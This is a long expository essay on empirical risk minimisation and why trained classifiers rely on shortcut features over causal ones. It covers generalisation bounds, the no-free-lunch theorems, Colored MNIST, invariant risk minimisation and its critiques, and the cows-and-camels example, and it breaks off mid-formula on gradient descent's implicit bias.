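# Empirical risk minimisation and the choice between causal and shortcut features

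## What empirical risk minimisation promises and what it leaves open

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the principle behind most supervised machine learning. A learning algorithm receives examples with known answers, searches a family of candidate rules, and returns one that makes the fewest or smallest errors on those examples. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik treats least squares and maximum likelihood as instances of ERM, so the principle covers much of classical statistics as well as the training of neural networks.

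A rule can do well on its training examples by relying on a correlation that does not hold elsewhere. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of such failures, reports that models for diagnosing pneumonia or dementia have relied on hospital identifiers or image quality instead of signs of disease. If one hospital treats most of the severe cases, an identifier on the image predicts the diagnosis until someone uses the model at another hospital. ERM judges a rule only by its errors on the training examples, so it has no direct way to distinguish a sign of disease from a sign of the hospital. Which of the two the trained model uses depends partly on the data and partly on the algorithm.

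### ERM as a formula

An *example* is a pair (x, y): an input x, such as a chest X-ray, and a *label* y, such as 1 for pneumonia and 0 for its absence. A rule h maps inputs to labels. The *loss* ℓ(h(x), y) scores a single prediction; the simplest choice, the 0-1 loss, is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Examples come from some probability distribution D, which nobody doing the training knows. The *risk* of a rule is its average loss over D:

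R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D

Its *empirical risk* is its average loss over the n training examples:

R̂(h) = (1/n) · [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

Under the 0-1 loss, then, the risk is the probability of an error on a fresh example and the empirical risk is the share of the training set that the rule gets wrong. The *hypothesis class* H is the set of rules open to the search, for instance all linear rules on the pixels, or all settings of the weights in a given network. ERM returns

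ĥ ∈ argmin R̂(h), over all h in H

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) defines the argmin as the set of all rules in H that reach the lowest empirical risk, which is why the definition of ERM uses "∈". ERM may return any member of this set.

The *Bayes-optimal predictor* has the lowest risk on D of any possible rule, so it serves as a benchmark. For the 0-1 loss, it predicts 1 exactly when the probability of label 1, given the input, is at least one half. Computing it requires knowing D, so it is never available in practice, but a learner with unlimited data and an unrestricted class of predictors would converge to it.

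### Why a low training error carries over

If a single rule h is chosen before anyone looks at the data, its losses on the n examples are independent draws with mean R(h). By the law of large numbers, their average approaches R(h) as n grows.

The same argument fails for the rule that ERM returns. As Sutherland (2025) explains in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, that rule depends on the whole training set, so its losses on the individual examples are no longer independent. Suppose there are a million rules that all guess at random, and a training set of twenty examples. At least one rule will probably get all twenty right, and in that case ERM will return a rule with an empirical risk of zero and a risk of one half. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give an extreme case, a rule that stores the training examples, repeats their labels, and answers 0 to everything else. It makes no training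 errors, but it is wrong half the time if half of all inputs have the label 1 and no single input has appreciable probability.

The solution is *uniform convergence*, a stronger property than the law of large numbers provides. It means that the empirical risk is close to the risk for *every* rule in H at once, so it is also close for the returned rule, however the search found it. For a finite class, the proof takes two steps.

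Hoeffding's inequality puts a number on the law of large numbers. For one fixed rule, with losses between 0 and 1,

P( |R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

The union bound then handles all the rules together: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. With |H| rules in the class,

P( some h in H has |R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2|H|·exp(−2nε²)

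Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class has a training error within ε of its risk.

With a million rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the fraction 2|H|/δ is 40 million and its natural logarithm is about 17.5. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0296, or about 3 percentage points. A rule from this class that errs on 8% of the training set has a risk between roughly 5% and 11%, with 95% confidence, however extensively the algorithm searched for it. For one rule fixed in advance, the same formula gives a margin of 1.4 points. Allowing a million rules only slightly more than doubles that margin, because the class size enters the formula only through its logarithm. A billion rules would give a margin of 3.5 points.

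This leads to a bound for ERM itself. The risk of ĥ is at most its training error plus ε. Because ĥ minimises training error, its training error is no higher than that of h*, the best rule in H. The training error of h* is at most R(h*) + ε. So R(ĥ) ≤ R(h*) + 2ε, which in the example puts ERM's risk within 6 percentage points of the lowest risk in H. The bound is relative to H, so if the best rule in H errs 40% of the time, ERM will return a rule that errs close to 40% of the time.

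The finite-class bound is too loose to explain much about large models. Sutherland applies it to a 100-megabyte network, counting every possible setting of its 800 million bits as a separate rule. Guaranteeing an error within 20 percentage points of the best, with 50% probability, then takes about 28 billion examples. The union bound treats two networks that differ by 0.00001 in one weight as if their errors were unrelated.

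Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced the raw count of rules with a measure that also works for infinite classes. A set of k points has 2ᵏ possible labelings with two labels. A class *shatters* the set if its rules can produce all of them, and its *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1, intervals 2, axis-aligned rectangles in the plane 4, and linear rules in n-dimensional space n + 1. Once the number of points exceeds the VC dimension d by more than one, the class can produce only polynomially many labelings of them, at most (en/d)ᵈ on n points, and this smaller count replaces |H| in the union bound. The sample size needed for accuracy ε then grows in proportion to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². The number of parameters is often a fair guide to d, but rules built on sin(θx) have a single parameter and infinite VC dimension. For two-label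 problems with the 0-1 loss, uniform convergence holds if and only if the VC dimension is finite, and in that case, in the textbook's wording, "any ERM rule" is a successful learner.

### What the guarantee assumes and where it stops

The derivation allows D to have any shape, but it requires that the training examples are independent draws from D and that the later data, which R(h) averages over, come from the same D. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, add that one can relax independence to stationarity (roughly, a source whose statistics stay constant), "but not much beyond".

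The result is strong because it holds for any ERM rule, however the algorithm searches for a minimiser. For the same reason, it does not show which minimiser a particular algorithm returns. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe ERM as picking a minimiser "with some arbitrary rule for breaking ties". This is harmless as long as the data keep coming from D, because all the tied rules have nearly the same risk. After a *distribution shift*, when the data encountered in use come from a different distribution D′, two tied rules can have quite different risks, and the bound does not apply to either risk.

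Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The input has two parts, a and b, each 0 or 1. The label always equals a, and b agrees with a more often than not. Consider the linear rules that predict 1 when w₁a + w₂b is at least (w₁ + w₂)/2. Every rule with w₁ larger than |w₂| makes zero errors, so (1, 0) and (1, 0.9) tie. Now suppose that in later use b can take the value −1. On the input a = 1, b = −1 the rule (1, 0.9) computes 0.1, which is below its threshold of 0.95, and predicts 0. The correct answer is 1, which the rule (1, 0) returns. Even infinitely many training sources of the same kind, each with its own rate of agreement between a and b, would leave the tie in place. (The trouble does need an unfamiliar value of b. While b stays at 0 or 1 the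 tied rules agree on every input, whatever happens to the correlation.)

No method does better without some limit on how the distribution can shift. Ahuja and colleagues point out that for any rule an algorithm might return, there is a distribution whose labels are always the opposite of the rule's predictions, so the rule's error there is 100%. A claim that a rule will work under new conditions therefore applies only to some range of conditions, and depends on something staying fixed across them.

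### Stable, causal and shortcut features

An *environment* is a source or condition that supplies data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one country or one year. A *stable feature* is a property of the input whose relation to the label is the same in all the environments considered. Ahuja and colleagues formalise this by requiring that the expected label given the feature be the same in every environment and that the feature carry some information about the label. A *shortcut feature*, which much of the literature calls spurious, predicts the label in training, but the expected label given the feature changes in other environments. Stable features are appealing because, if the relation holds in every environment and the error is low in the training environments, the error stays low in new ones. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) makes this result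 precise, and methods that search for such invariance across environments start from it.

A *causal feature* is a cause of the label, so intervening on it alone can change the label. Smoking is a causal feature for lung cancer, but a cough is not, because suppressing the cough does not affect the tumour. The relation between the label and all its direct causes taken together is stable under any change that leaves the label's own mechanism intact. The relation between the label and a single cause can shift when the other causes change.

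Stability is the weaker property, since a feature can be stable without being a cause. Suppose a disease is equally common at every hospital in a group and produces fever in 90% of patients at each one. Suppose also that the rate of fever among people without the disease is the same at every hospital. The probability of disease given fever is then identical across the group, so fever is a stable feature, although it is an effect of the disease. At a hospital where the disease is ten times as common, that probability is higher, so fever is no longer stable once that hospital is included. Ahuja and colleagues note in a footnote that the stable features are causal in many examples in the literature, but not always. A rule that works in every environment tried so far may therefore work only because of which environments were chosen. There is more reason to expect a rule based on causal features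 to work in new environments, but only if the mechanism by which those features produce the outcome stays the same.

The label's mechanism also depends on where the labels come from. When a person labels a photograph with the animal it shows, the animal's shape in the photograph is a cause of the label, regardless of how species and shape are related biologically.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* instead defines a correlation as spurious if it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut appears when a model relies on such a correlation. Some of these correlations exist in the world, as between water birds and water. Others come from how the data was collected, as when only the pictures of one class carry a photographer's signature. Under this definition, a feature can be a shortcut even if its relation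 to the label never changes. Defining shortcuts by change makes it possible to test for them with data from a second environment, but it misses a model that relies on an irrelevant feature and still predicts correctly in every environment examined.

### Why every learner needs an inductive bias

The no-free-lunch theorems, due to David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer in the 1990s, show that ties among rules are normal in learning, not just in small examples.

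Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the theorem with bowls of oats. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them tasty or not tasty. A learner tastes six of the eight. Four labellings fit those six, one for each way of labelling the other two. Whatever the learner predicts for the other two, it is entirely right under one of the four labellings, half right under two, and entirely wrong under one. Its error on them, averaged over the four labellings, is therefore one half, the same as guessing. This holds for every learner, including one that systematically predicts the opposite of the pattern so far. If H contains all 256 labellings, ERM finds four rules tied at zero training error, and the data give no reason to prefer any of them.

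Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version whose conclusion involves no averaging. For any learner and any training set size below half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution on which some rule has zero risk, but the learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of returning a rule with risk of at least 1/8. The proof pairs labelings that differ only on a single unseen input. Both labelings in a pair produce the same training data, so the learner gives the same answer on that input for both and is wrong for exactly one.

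Researchers disagree about how much follows from this. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the average gives every labelling equal weight, which amounts to assuming that past examples carry no information about new ones, and so that learning is impossible. The objection seems right, but it doesn't refute the weaker conclusion that no procedure that takes only data as input succeeds in every situation where some procedure would. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also show why this weaker conclusion is no argument against ERM. For a class of moderate size, the same mathematics shows that minimising training error converges to the best rule in the class and that *maximising* it converges to the worst.

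The theorem does establish that every learner needs an *inductive bias*, a preference for one rule over another that fits the training data equally well. The bias can come from the choice of H, which excludes some rules before training starts. Sterkenburg and Grünwald mostly use the term in this sense. It can also come from whatever selects among the remaining rules. A penalty on large weights is a bias written into the objective. An *implicit bias* comes from the optimiser rather than the objective, as when gradient descent on a linear model moves toward the max-margin classifier, the smallest-norm rule that classifies every training example correctly by at least a fixed margin. For neural networks, H is so large that it excludes very little, and most of the selection happens during training. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that in deep learning "a clean separation of method and model"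 is much more contentious, which makes it harder to say what assumption a trained network rests on.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that a general preference for labelings with short descriptions is enough for learning on data that have such structure. The same kind of preference can also favour a shortcut when the shortcut is the simpler of two features that fit, and the survey of shortcut learning names this simplicity bias as one of the reasons models use shortcuts. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats underspecification, the existence of many models for one learning problem, as a condition in its own right. It concludes that ERM alone cannot guarantee success after a shift, so reliable methods need further information specific to the task.

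### A better predictor, or a broken tie

That conclusion covers two situations. In both, a model trained by ERM uses a shortcut and its accuracy collapses in a new environment, but the causes and possible remedies differ.

*The shortcut lowers the risk.* Suppose half of all patients have pneumonia, a shadow on the lung gives the right diagnosis 80% of the time, and a hospital's mark on the film gives it 90% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the mark is right in 18 cases out of 26. The Bayes-optimal predictor on this distribution therefore always follows the mark and has a risk of 10%, while a rule that reads only the shadow has a risk of 20%. The mark rule is the correct result for ERM, and more data or a better optimiser makes that result more certain. At a new hospital where the mark carries no information, the mark rule's risk rises to 50%, while the shadow rule's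 stays at 20%. Choosing the shadow rule means accepting lower accuracy on the training distribution, which has to be justified by something beyond the pooled training data.

*A stable feature already suffices.* Suppose instead that a radiologist labelled the films by looking at the shadow alone, and that the shadow fixes the label. The mark still agrees with the label 90% of the time, but it adds no information beyond the shadow. A rule that uses only the mark errs on 10% of the examples, so with enough data ERM excludes it in favour of rules that make no errors. These include the rule that uses only the shadow, but also rules that combine the two features, like (1, 0.9) above. If the mark happens to be right on every training film, the rule that uses only the mark ties with them too. The algorithm's inductive bias determines which of the tied rules it learns, so a different bias could remove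 the shortcut without lowering training accuracy.

Ahuja and colleagues draw the same distinction under the names *partially* and *fully informative* invariant features. The features are fully informative if the rest of the input adds no information about the label. Prediction can still be imperfect. If the radiologist mislabels 5% of the films at random, the shadow still contains all the information the film holds about the label. They place most human-labelled datasets in this category, with exceptions such as blurred pictures, where the annotator may have relied on the background too. If they are right, image classifiers fail mostly because training selects a shortcut over a relevant feature that predicts equally well. The survey's first explanation for shortcut learning, that the shortcut may be easier to learn than the relevant feature, fits the fully informative case. Its second, that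 the relevant feature may be noisier and the shortcut therefore a better predictor in the data at hand, fits the partially informative case.

The tie also depends on the loss. The 0-1 loss depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls, so many different rules can have zero error. Squared loss in a linear regression penalises every deviation, so when the stable features are fully informative and no input is redundant, the only minimiser puts no weight on the shortcut. Ahuja and colleagues accordingly list ERM as succeeding in that case and failing in the corresponding classification problem.

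The lowest-risk rule also depends on the hypothesis class H. If the shadow's outline is too intricate for any rule in H to use fully, as it might be for linear rules on pixels, then the best rule in H may well use the mark to lower the risk, even though the shadow determines the label. In a richer class that can use the shadow fully, a rule that uses the mark could only tie with one that doesn't.

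## Coloured digits, where the shortcut lowers the training risk

Colored MNIST is an artificial dataset in which a shortcut predicts the label better than the label's cause does. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues made it from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, to test an alternative to ERM. They set every probability in it, so we can work out the lowest-risk rule by hand and compare it with what a network learns.

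The construction has three steps:

1. Each image receives a preliminary label: 0 if the digit is 0 to 4, and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
2. A random 25% of these labels flip, which gives the final label.
3. Images with final label 1 become red and the others green, except that some get the opposite colour: 20% of them in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

Colour therefore agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. The digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in all three.

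### The best rule on the training data

The two training environments are the same size, so colour is right 85% of the time in the pooled data. Given the label, shape and colour are independent. The probability that an image's shape indicates 1 and its colour indicates 0 is therefore 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 if the label is 0, and 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 if the label is 1. The two labels are about equally common, so the probability that colour is right for such an image is 0.2125/(0.2125 + 0.1125), or about 0.65.

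The Bayes-optimal predictor on the pooled data therefore follows colour on every image and is right 85% of the time. Shape affects only its confidence, which rises to 0.94 when shape and colour agree. When they disagree, colour is still more likely to be right in each training environment separately, with probability 0.57 in the first and 0.75 in the second, so pooling does not cause the preference for colour. Colour predicts the label better than shape as long as it is right more than 75% of the time.

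In the test environment the colour rule scores 10% and the shape rule still scores 75%. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reach the same result by reducing each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. As with the hospital's mark, ERM has made no mistake, because the colour rule has the lowest training risk. (Shape is not the best guide in the test environment either, since predicting the opposite of the colour would score 90%. The advantage of shape is that its accuracy does not depend on which environment comes next.)

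The label noise makes colour worth using only because colour depends on the label *after* the flip. Colour therefore carries information about which labels flipped, while the digit carries none. If colour had depended on the preliminary label, it would have added nothing to shape, and the lowest-risk rule would have followed shape. In the terms of Ahuja and colleagues, shape is only partially informative here.

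### What the networks learned

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks with ERM and with their own method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM). As a control, they trained a network with ERM on grey versions of the images. The table compares the networks' average accuracies over ten runs with the calculated values.

| Rule or model | Training environments (%) | Test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
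| Follow colour (calculated) | 85 | 10 |
| Follow shape (calculated) | 75 | 75 |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

The ERM network scored above 85% in training, which no rule can do on fresh data from these environments, so it must also have memorised some of the flipped labels. Its test accuracy of 17.1% is what a rule would score if it followed colour in about eight of every nine cases where colour and shape disagree, and shape in the rest. The grey-scale control came close to the 75% ceiling, so a network of this kind can learn the shapes well enough. When colour was available, ERM mostly used it because it lowered the training loss.

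IRM's 66.9% is a large improvement, but Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by accuracy in the test environment, which a real user would not have. *Fishr* (2021) reports that they ran a random search over 50 trials and ended with a penalty weight of about 91,000 that took effect after 190 warm-up steps. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with random settings and squared loss. IRM usually had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, but the run with the best training objective did worse in the test than a model that always outputs zero.

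### Why causal predictors are invariant

The shape rule has the higher training risk, so a method that prefers it needs some other criterion. Arjovsky and colleagues took theirs from causal inference. In a *structural equation model*, each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes and independent noise. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations. If it leaves the label's equation alone, the label's distribution given its direct causes cannot change, because the function and the noise are the same.

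In Colored MNIST, all three environments use the same equation for the label, which takes the digit's class and flips it 25% of the time. Only the equation for colour differs. The label therefore matches the class given by the digit's shape 75% of the time in every environment, while the probability of the label given the colour changes between environments.

The economist Trygve Haavelmo discussed this property in 1944 and called it *autonomy*. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, used it to search for causes. Their method, *invariant causal prediction*, tests for every subset of the candidate variables whether one regression on that subset fits all environments, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors. It returns only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. The true set of direct causes passes with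 high probability, and whenever it does, every variable returned is a direct cause.

In one example, from gene knockout experiments, the activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in the knockout samples than in ordinary ones, although none of these knockouts targets it. The difference is no longer significant after conditioning on the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, which is therefore a plausible cause of YMR321C's activity.

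The method is cautious and returns nothing if all the environments are identical and the data are Gaussian, because every subset then passes, including the empty one. An effect of the label can also pass the test, as fever would in the group of similar hospitals. Kamath and colleagues generate the label first in their two-bit version and treat the shape as its noisy effect, which gives exactly the same data as generating the label from the shape. A predictor that is invariant across environments may therefore be causal, but determining the direction of cause and effect requires other information.

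An invariant predictor is not always the best one in a new environment. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves that it is the best if it depends only on the label's causes and minimises the training risk, provided the causes take no values in the new environment that were absent from training. The paper's model assumes that the remaining features add no information about the label once the causes are known. Colored MNIST violates this assumption because colour depends on the label. There, using only the causes conflicts with minimising the training risk, so a method has to give up some training accuracy to get invariance.

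### From selecting variables to learning a representation

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of meaningful variables. Each Colored MNIST image has 14 by 14 pixels and two colour channels, which makes 392 inputs, none of which causes anything by itself. These inputs have about 10¹¹⁸ subsets. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) notes that existing methods for general invariance learning still rely on explicit or implicit exhaustive search.

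The requirement that the errors have the same distribution everywhere can also be too strict. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with a cause X₁ and an effect X₂ of a numerical target Y:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. A regression on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. A regression on both variables gives X₂ the coefficient σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 and 0.95 respectively. ERM on the pooled data therefore relies heavily on X₂ and has a very large error if someone later sets X₂ to a million. Invariant causal prediction rejects X₁ as well, because the variance of the errors around the correct line differs between the environments (10 and 20).

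IRM requires only that the *expected* label match across environments, and it learns the variables instead of selecting them. It splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. With Rᵉ for the risk in environment e, the objective is

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to w ∈ argmin Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ), over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

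The sum is the ordinary ERM objective. The constraint requires a single classifier on the features to be the best one in every training environment. A representation violates the constraint if retraining the classifier on one environment alone would improve it there.

On the coloured digits, suppose Φ keeps both shape and colour. When the two indicate different labels, the best classifier gives the label indicated by colour a probability of 0.57 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, so no single classifier is best in both. The same problem arises if Φ keeps only colour, which predicts the label with probability 0.80 in the first environment and 0.90 in the second. If Φ keeps only shape, that probability is 0.75 in both environments, so the same classifier is best in both. This is also true if Φ discards everything, but the risk is then higher, so IRM selects shape.

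This depends on a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, such as squared loss or cross-entropy. Under the 0-1 loss, "follow colour" is the best classifier in both training environments, so the constraint would not exclude it.

The constraint contains a minimisation of its own for every environment, which makes the problem very hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore trained their networks on an approximation called IRMv1:

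minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇ Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient taken with respect to w at w = 1

Here Φ is the whole model and outputs a score. The classifier is a single number w, fixed at 1, that multiplies the score. The gradient measures whether scaling all the scores up or down would lower the risk in environment e. If it is zero in every environment and the loss is convex, no rescaling lowers the risk in any environment. The weight λ sets how heavily the objective penalises nonzero gradients, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

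In a small example of the penalty, label, shape and colour are coded as +1 or −1, the loss is half the squared error, and the score is c times the colour. The gradient in an environment is then c(c − m), where m is the average product of colour and label, which is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. The best single value for the pooled data is c = 0.7, which gives gradients of +0.07 and −0.07. Only c = 0 makes both gradients zero. For shape, m is 0.5 in both environments, so c = 0.5 makes both gradients zero. The colour score has a total risk of 0.51, against 0.75 for the shape score, and its squared gradients add up to 0.0098. So λ has to exceed roughly 25 for this shape score to have a lower IRMv1 objective than this colour score.

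### What the objections establish

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked how many environments IRM needs. In their model, the label shifts the average of every feature up or down. The size of this shift is the same in every environment for the invariant features, but varies between environments for the *environmental* features, which are the potential shortcuts. The learner has unlimited data from each of E environments.

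Suppose first that the observed input is a linear function of these features and the representation is linear too. IRM then recovers the invariant predictor if and only if E is greater than the number of environmental features, dₑ. With dₑ or fewer environments, some weighted combination of shortcuts looks invariant. The combination's average shift divided by its variance must equal the same constant in every environment, which gives one equation per environment. There are dₑ unknown weights and at most dₑ equations, so a solution exists as long as the shifts are linearly independent. The best coefficient on this combination is the same in every training environment, so the combination satisfies IRM's constraint exactly. It also adds information about the label, which lowers the risk, so IRM selects a predictor that includes it over one that uses the invariant features alone.

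Colored MNIST has one shortcut and two training environments, so by this count it has just enough. Photographs may have hundreds of shortcuts, but few datasets come from hundreds of distinct sources. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved that a certain number of environments is sufficient, and that number also grows with the dimension of the input. They called the result pessimistic because two environments had often been enough in their experiments. Experiments with a single binary shortcut can't settle whether two would often be enough for photographs.

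For non-linear models the objection is more basic. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training data and behaves like the ERM solution everywhere else. They draw a ball around the average environmental features of each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of its examples. The share of training examples outside the balls shrinks exponentially with the number of environmental features, dₑ. With 100 such features and one reasonable choice of radius, it is below four in a million. The IRMv1 penalty is of the order of that share squared, so it is almost zero. In an environment far enough from all the balls, nearly every example falls outside them, and the predictor uses the shortcuts as ERM does. If the correlations have also reversed strongly enough, its error rate exceeds 97% minus a small correction.

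Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in this setting. They prove that the IRM objective fails to exclude such a predictor, but not that training would find it. Whether a network learns this predictor or the truly invariant one depends on the algorithm's inductive bias, a dependence IRM was meant to remove.

Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 can fail even with few features and simple functions. In their example, shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, while colour does so 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. ERM already relies mostly on shape here. The strict version of IRMv1, which requires gradients of exactly zero, relies on colour more than ERM does. When colour is right only 10% of the time, IRMv1's loss is 0.38, against 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the invariant predictor. Its predictions are overconfident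 when shape and colour agree and underconfident when they conflict. These errors cancel in the gradient in both training environments, so the penalty is zero. Adding more environments in which colour is right more than 72% of the time doesn't change the result.

A network that has already learned colour may also keep relying on it, even when the invariant solution has a lower IRMv1 objective. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) mapped this objective on the two-bit problem and found that it often rises along the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one.

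### Repairs and replies since 2025

In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) observe that IRM variants often fail to beat well-tuned ERM. They prove that if the total training risk is at most δ, the squared gradient in every environment is at most a constant times δ. A large network that fits nearly every training label therefore has a small IRM penalty whichever features it uses.

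Their fix squares the gradient for each example before averaging, so errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. It then combines the environments' penalties with weights that may be negative, which imitates an environment more extreme than any in the training set. In their experiments on simulated data and four image datasets, this method consistently outperformed other IRM variants. It probably helps less once a network fits every training example exactly, because each example's gradient is then zero and there are no differences between environments to extrapolate.

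A penalty of this kind works only if the shortcut's strength varies across the training environments. If colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in both environments, the penalty would not rule out any representation, and IRM would return the colour rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that when the shortcut correlation is the same in all training environments, it is impossible to tell from the data that it is unstable. Researchers often supply the variation themselves, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) does in its tests of IRM on text. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) replaces the variation with an extra assumption and tries to identify the causal predictor from a single distribution.

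The methods can work when the training environments vary suitably. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) tested thirteen of them on MNIST digits with 25% label noise and a bright marker as the shortcut, using four training environments. Four combinations of method and penalty strength λ performed nearly as well as a model that sees only the digit. The required strength differed between methods, so choosing λ without access to the test environment remains a problem.

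*Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) questions whether strict invariance is the right aim. It adds a version of Colored MNIST in which colour directly affects the label, by an amount that differs between environments. Colour is then a cause but not a stable feature, and discarding it loses useful information. The method explicitly models the environment's influence, so it can use colour in this version without relying on it too much in the version where colour is only correlated with the label.

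Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors, concedes in *Against All Likelihood* that the evidence for IRM over ERM "was limited". He blames the optimisation problem and the labels, since a single label gives very little information about which mechanism produced a prediction. He still defends the principle, which he restates as requiring the label to be independent of the environment given the representation. He proposes applying it to language models when they answer questions, by putting the same question in several contexts, such as the perspectives of different medical specialists, and keeping only what the answers have in common. He offers this as a sketch, without experiments. He notes that the contexts of one model are not independent sources, so an error that runs through its whole training corpus would survive the comparison.

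## Cows and camels, where a perfect feature is available and the background is still used

In Colored MNIST, networks followed colour because it predicted the label better than shape did. That doesn't explain why image classifiers use the background in ordinary photographs of cows, since a cow's shape is enough to identify it on a beach as well as on grass. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tried a commercial image tagger on both kinds of picture. The tagger labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included water and seashore but no animal.

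They then measured the problem with automatic wildlife cameras at 20 places in the American Southwest. A network trained on images from ten of the places misclassified 19% of new images from those ten and 41% of images from nine others. Cropping the images to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at unfamiliar places was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. Lighting and camera type also vary from place to place, so the background may not account for the whole gap.

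Later papers added camels to the cow example. In training, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand; in the test the backgrounds swap, and accuracy drops. The animal's shape fully determines its label, while the background is wrong for every cow on sand. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) therefore argue, in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, that the existing explanations for such a drop don't fit this task. The Colored MNIST explanation applies when the stable feature predicts the label imperfectly, and another, that training favours the simpler feature, applies when both features predict the label perfectly. Nagarajan and colleagues show that a classifier can still put weight on the background, even when a linear boundary based on shape alone separates the classes.

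### Tasks that should be easy

To isolate the cause, they consider only tasks that satisfy five constraints. Each constraint removes a simpler reason for ERM to fail.

1. *The stable feature determines the label in every environment.* Otherwise the lowest-risk rule may need the shortcut, as in Colored MNIST.
2. *The stable feature has the same distribution in every environment.* Otherwise the new examples may simply be harder. Suppose the true threshold is −0.5 but all training values are ±2 or ±3. A max-margin classifier puts its threshold at 0 and then gets a positive example at −0.4 wrong.
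3. *Given the label, the two features are independent.* Otherwise they can form a joint pattern. If they always add up to 1 in one class and −1 in the other, the max-margin classifier uses their sum, although the stable feature alone would do.
4. *The shortcut is a single number that takes only two values in training, +B and −B.* This excludes tasks with many weak shortcuts, whose sum can predict every training label.
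5. *The two features occupy separate inputs.* Suppose one input holds the shape, coded as ±1, and another holds the shape plus a background value of ±0.5. The second input always has the correct sign, so the max-margin classifier uses it and takes in the background as well.

The simplest task that meets all five has two inputs. The label y is +1 or −1, the shape input equals y, and the background input equals yB with probability p and −yB otherwise. This gives four points, which stand for cows on grass, camels on sand, cows on sand and camels on grass. Examples whose background indicates the right label form the *majority group*, and the rest form the *minority group*. In Nagarajan's slides on the paper, each class has 45 majority and 5 minority examples, so p is 0.9.

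### The limit of gradient descent

Many linear rules classify all four points correctly, so the weight on the background depends on which rule training selects. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* which direction the weights approach under this method.

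Their theorem covers the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin: the label times the score w·x. Suppose the data are *linearly separable*, meaning that some weight vector w gives every example a positive margin. Doubling that w doubles all the margins and lowers the loss, so no finite w minimises it. The weights therefore grow without limit during training. Predictions depend only on their direction, and the theorem describes how the weights develop after t steps:

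w(t) = ŵ · ln t + ρ(t)

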